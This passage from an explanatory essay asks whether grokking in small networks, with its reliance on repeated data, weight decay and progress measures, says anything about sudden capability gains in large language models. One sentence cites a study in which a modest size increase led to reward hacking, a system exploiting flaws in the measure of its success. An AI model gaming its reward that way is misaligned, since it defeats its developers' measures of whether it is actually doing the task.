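The two kinds of training differ even over the same number of periods. In one period, the addition network goes through its training set 1,000 times, which renews any answers it has stored. In the Nemotron 3 Super run, one period covers only about 2% of the training tokens, so what the model stored from a passage it saw once can fade without being renewed.

Weight decay is also stronger in the addition study than in the Nemotron run, although its effect lasts about equally long in both. Adam rescales gradients, so a steady gradient moves a weight θ by about η per step, while weight decay shrinks it by ηλθ. The two balance at θ = 1/λ, which is 1 in the addition study and 10 in the Nemotron run.

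The effects of weight decay and repetition are hard to separate because the best weight decay rises with the number of epochs. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with 30 million parameters needed a weight decay as high as 1.6 for larger numbers of epochs. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that the value with the lowest pretraining loss can be above 0.1, depending on how the model trains. Varying the number of epochs at a constant weight decay can therefore exaggerate the harm from repetition, but retuning weight decay for each run changes both variables at once. Researchers can run both sweeps to measure how much of the harm better tuning removes.

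### What toy findings are worth

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) describes grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis as edge cases, meaning effects that challenge researchers' intuitions but rarely appear in practical applications. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could reach the same accuracy if trained on its own.

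They point out that grokking occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. On other kinds of data, researchers have mostly produced it by making the initial weights unusually large. Li and colleagues report local grokking in OLMoE, but even they write that the kind seen in small networks, where most test examples improve together, can't be found in language-model pretraining.

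Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude that explaining grokking for its own sake has little value, because it doesn't solve a problem practitioners have. They recommend using such effects to test broad theories of deep learning instead of building a separate hypothesis for each effect. For example, they credit research on grokking with improving understanding of lazy and rich training and drawing attention to numerical problems in the softmax. They also want researchers to register predictions in advance and do more to reconcile competing explanations.

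Their argument is convincing for ordinary pretraining, where the fresh-data controls also give little reason to expect grokking. It is less convincing for future training, because practices change. Developers already repeat some openly licensed sources up to 16 times, and in some experiments fine-tuning on worked solutions gave the best results with 16 or more passes. Findings about repeated data could become more relevant as new text runs short.

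Another reply is that a toy task with a small, fixed set of possible inputs can be analyzed much more completely than a language model. Nanda and colleagues could run their network on every possible input for modular addition and check the proposed algorithm part by part. A single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in each of 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer. When they replaced those neurons' outputs with simple formulas in sines and cosines, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

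That analysis made it possible to define the restricted and excluded losses, which are *progress measures*, quantities that change gradually before a sudden improvement in performance. Defining them took a lot of manual work, and they apply to small networks on one task. But Nanda and colleagues suggest that mechanisms found in small models could guide measurements in larger ones, as they did for induction heads, or that researchers could eventually automate the search for progress measures.

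Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves count better progress measures among the benefits of studying grokking. The remaining disagreement is whether the delay is worth explaining in its own right. For someone interested in pretraining, sudden improvement on fresh data is probably a better subject than grokking, since it also involves hidden progress, as in Barak and colleagues' parity task. But a task with few enough inputs to analyze completely usually has too few for long training without repetition.

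### From grokking to unforeseen capabilities

People often take grokking as a reason to expect large models to acquire new capabilities suddenly and without warning. This inference holds only if sudden improvement doesn't depend on conditions specific to small closed datasets, and if no measurement would reveal the change in advance.

When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on new examples at every step, the loss still fell abruptly, so the abrupt drop didn't depend on repetition. But these fresh-data controls don't show that, without repetition, a model can suddenly learn a general rule long after memorizing its training data. That delay appeared only when examples were reused.

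*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that longer training can cause "qualitative shifts from memorization to understanding" without additional data, and presents this as relevant to the shortage of text. Experiments that repeated whole corpora don't support this so far, although they may have been too short to show such a shift. Much longer training is hardly practical at full scale, since 10,000 passes over 1 trillion tokens would require 400 times as many tokens as Nemotron 3 Super was trained on. Also, much of what a language model memorizes, such as the text of *Harry Potter*, follows no general rule that the model could learn instead.

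A sudden change during training also differs from a sudden change between models of different sizes. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the risks of unexpected capabilities with a study in which a 30% increase in parameters could lead to reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in the measure of its success. Grokking is not direct evidence for such jumps between model sizes. The advantage from induction heads, for example, appears abruptly during training but ends up similar across model sizes, so comparing finished models would show no jump.

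Whether such changes come without warning depends partly on what researchers measure. On some benchmarks, small models score no better than chance, so the scores can't show whether a change in training data helps. While developing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues instead measured the probability models gave to the correct answers, expressed in bits per byte. This continuous measure can improve while benchmark scores are still at chance. They used it to choose training data in experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters.

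This method requires a test for the capability and a known correct answer, so it can't reveal a capability that nobody has thought to test. It may also fail when the parts of a mechanism are useful only together, as in the parity calculation, where early progress was visible in the weights but not in the answers.
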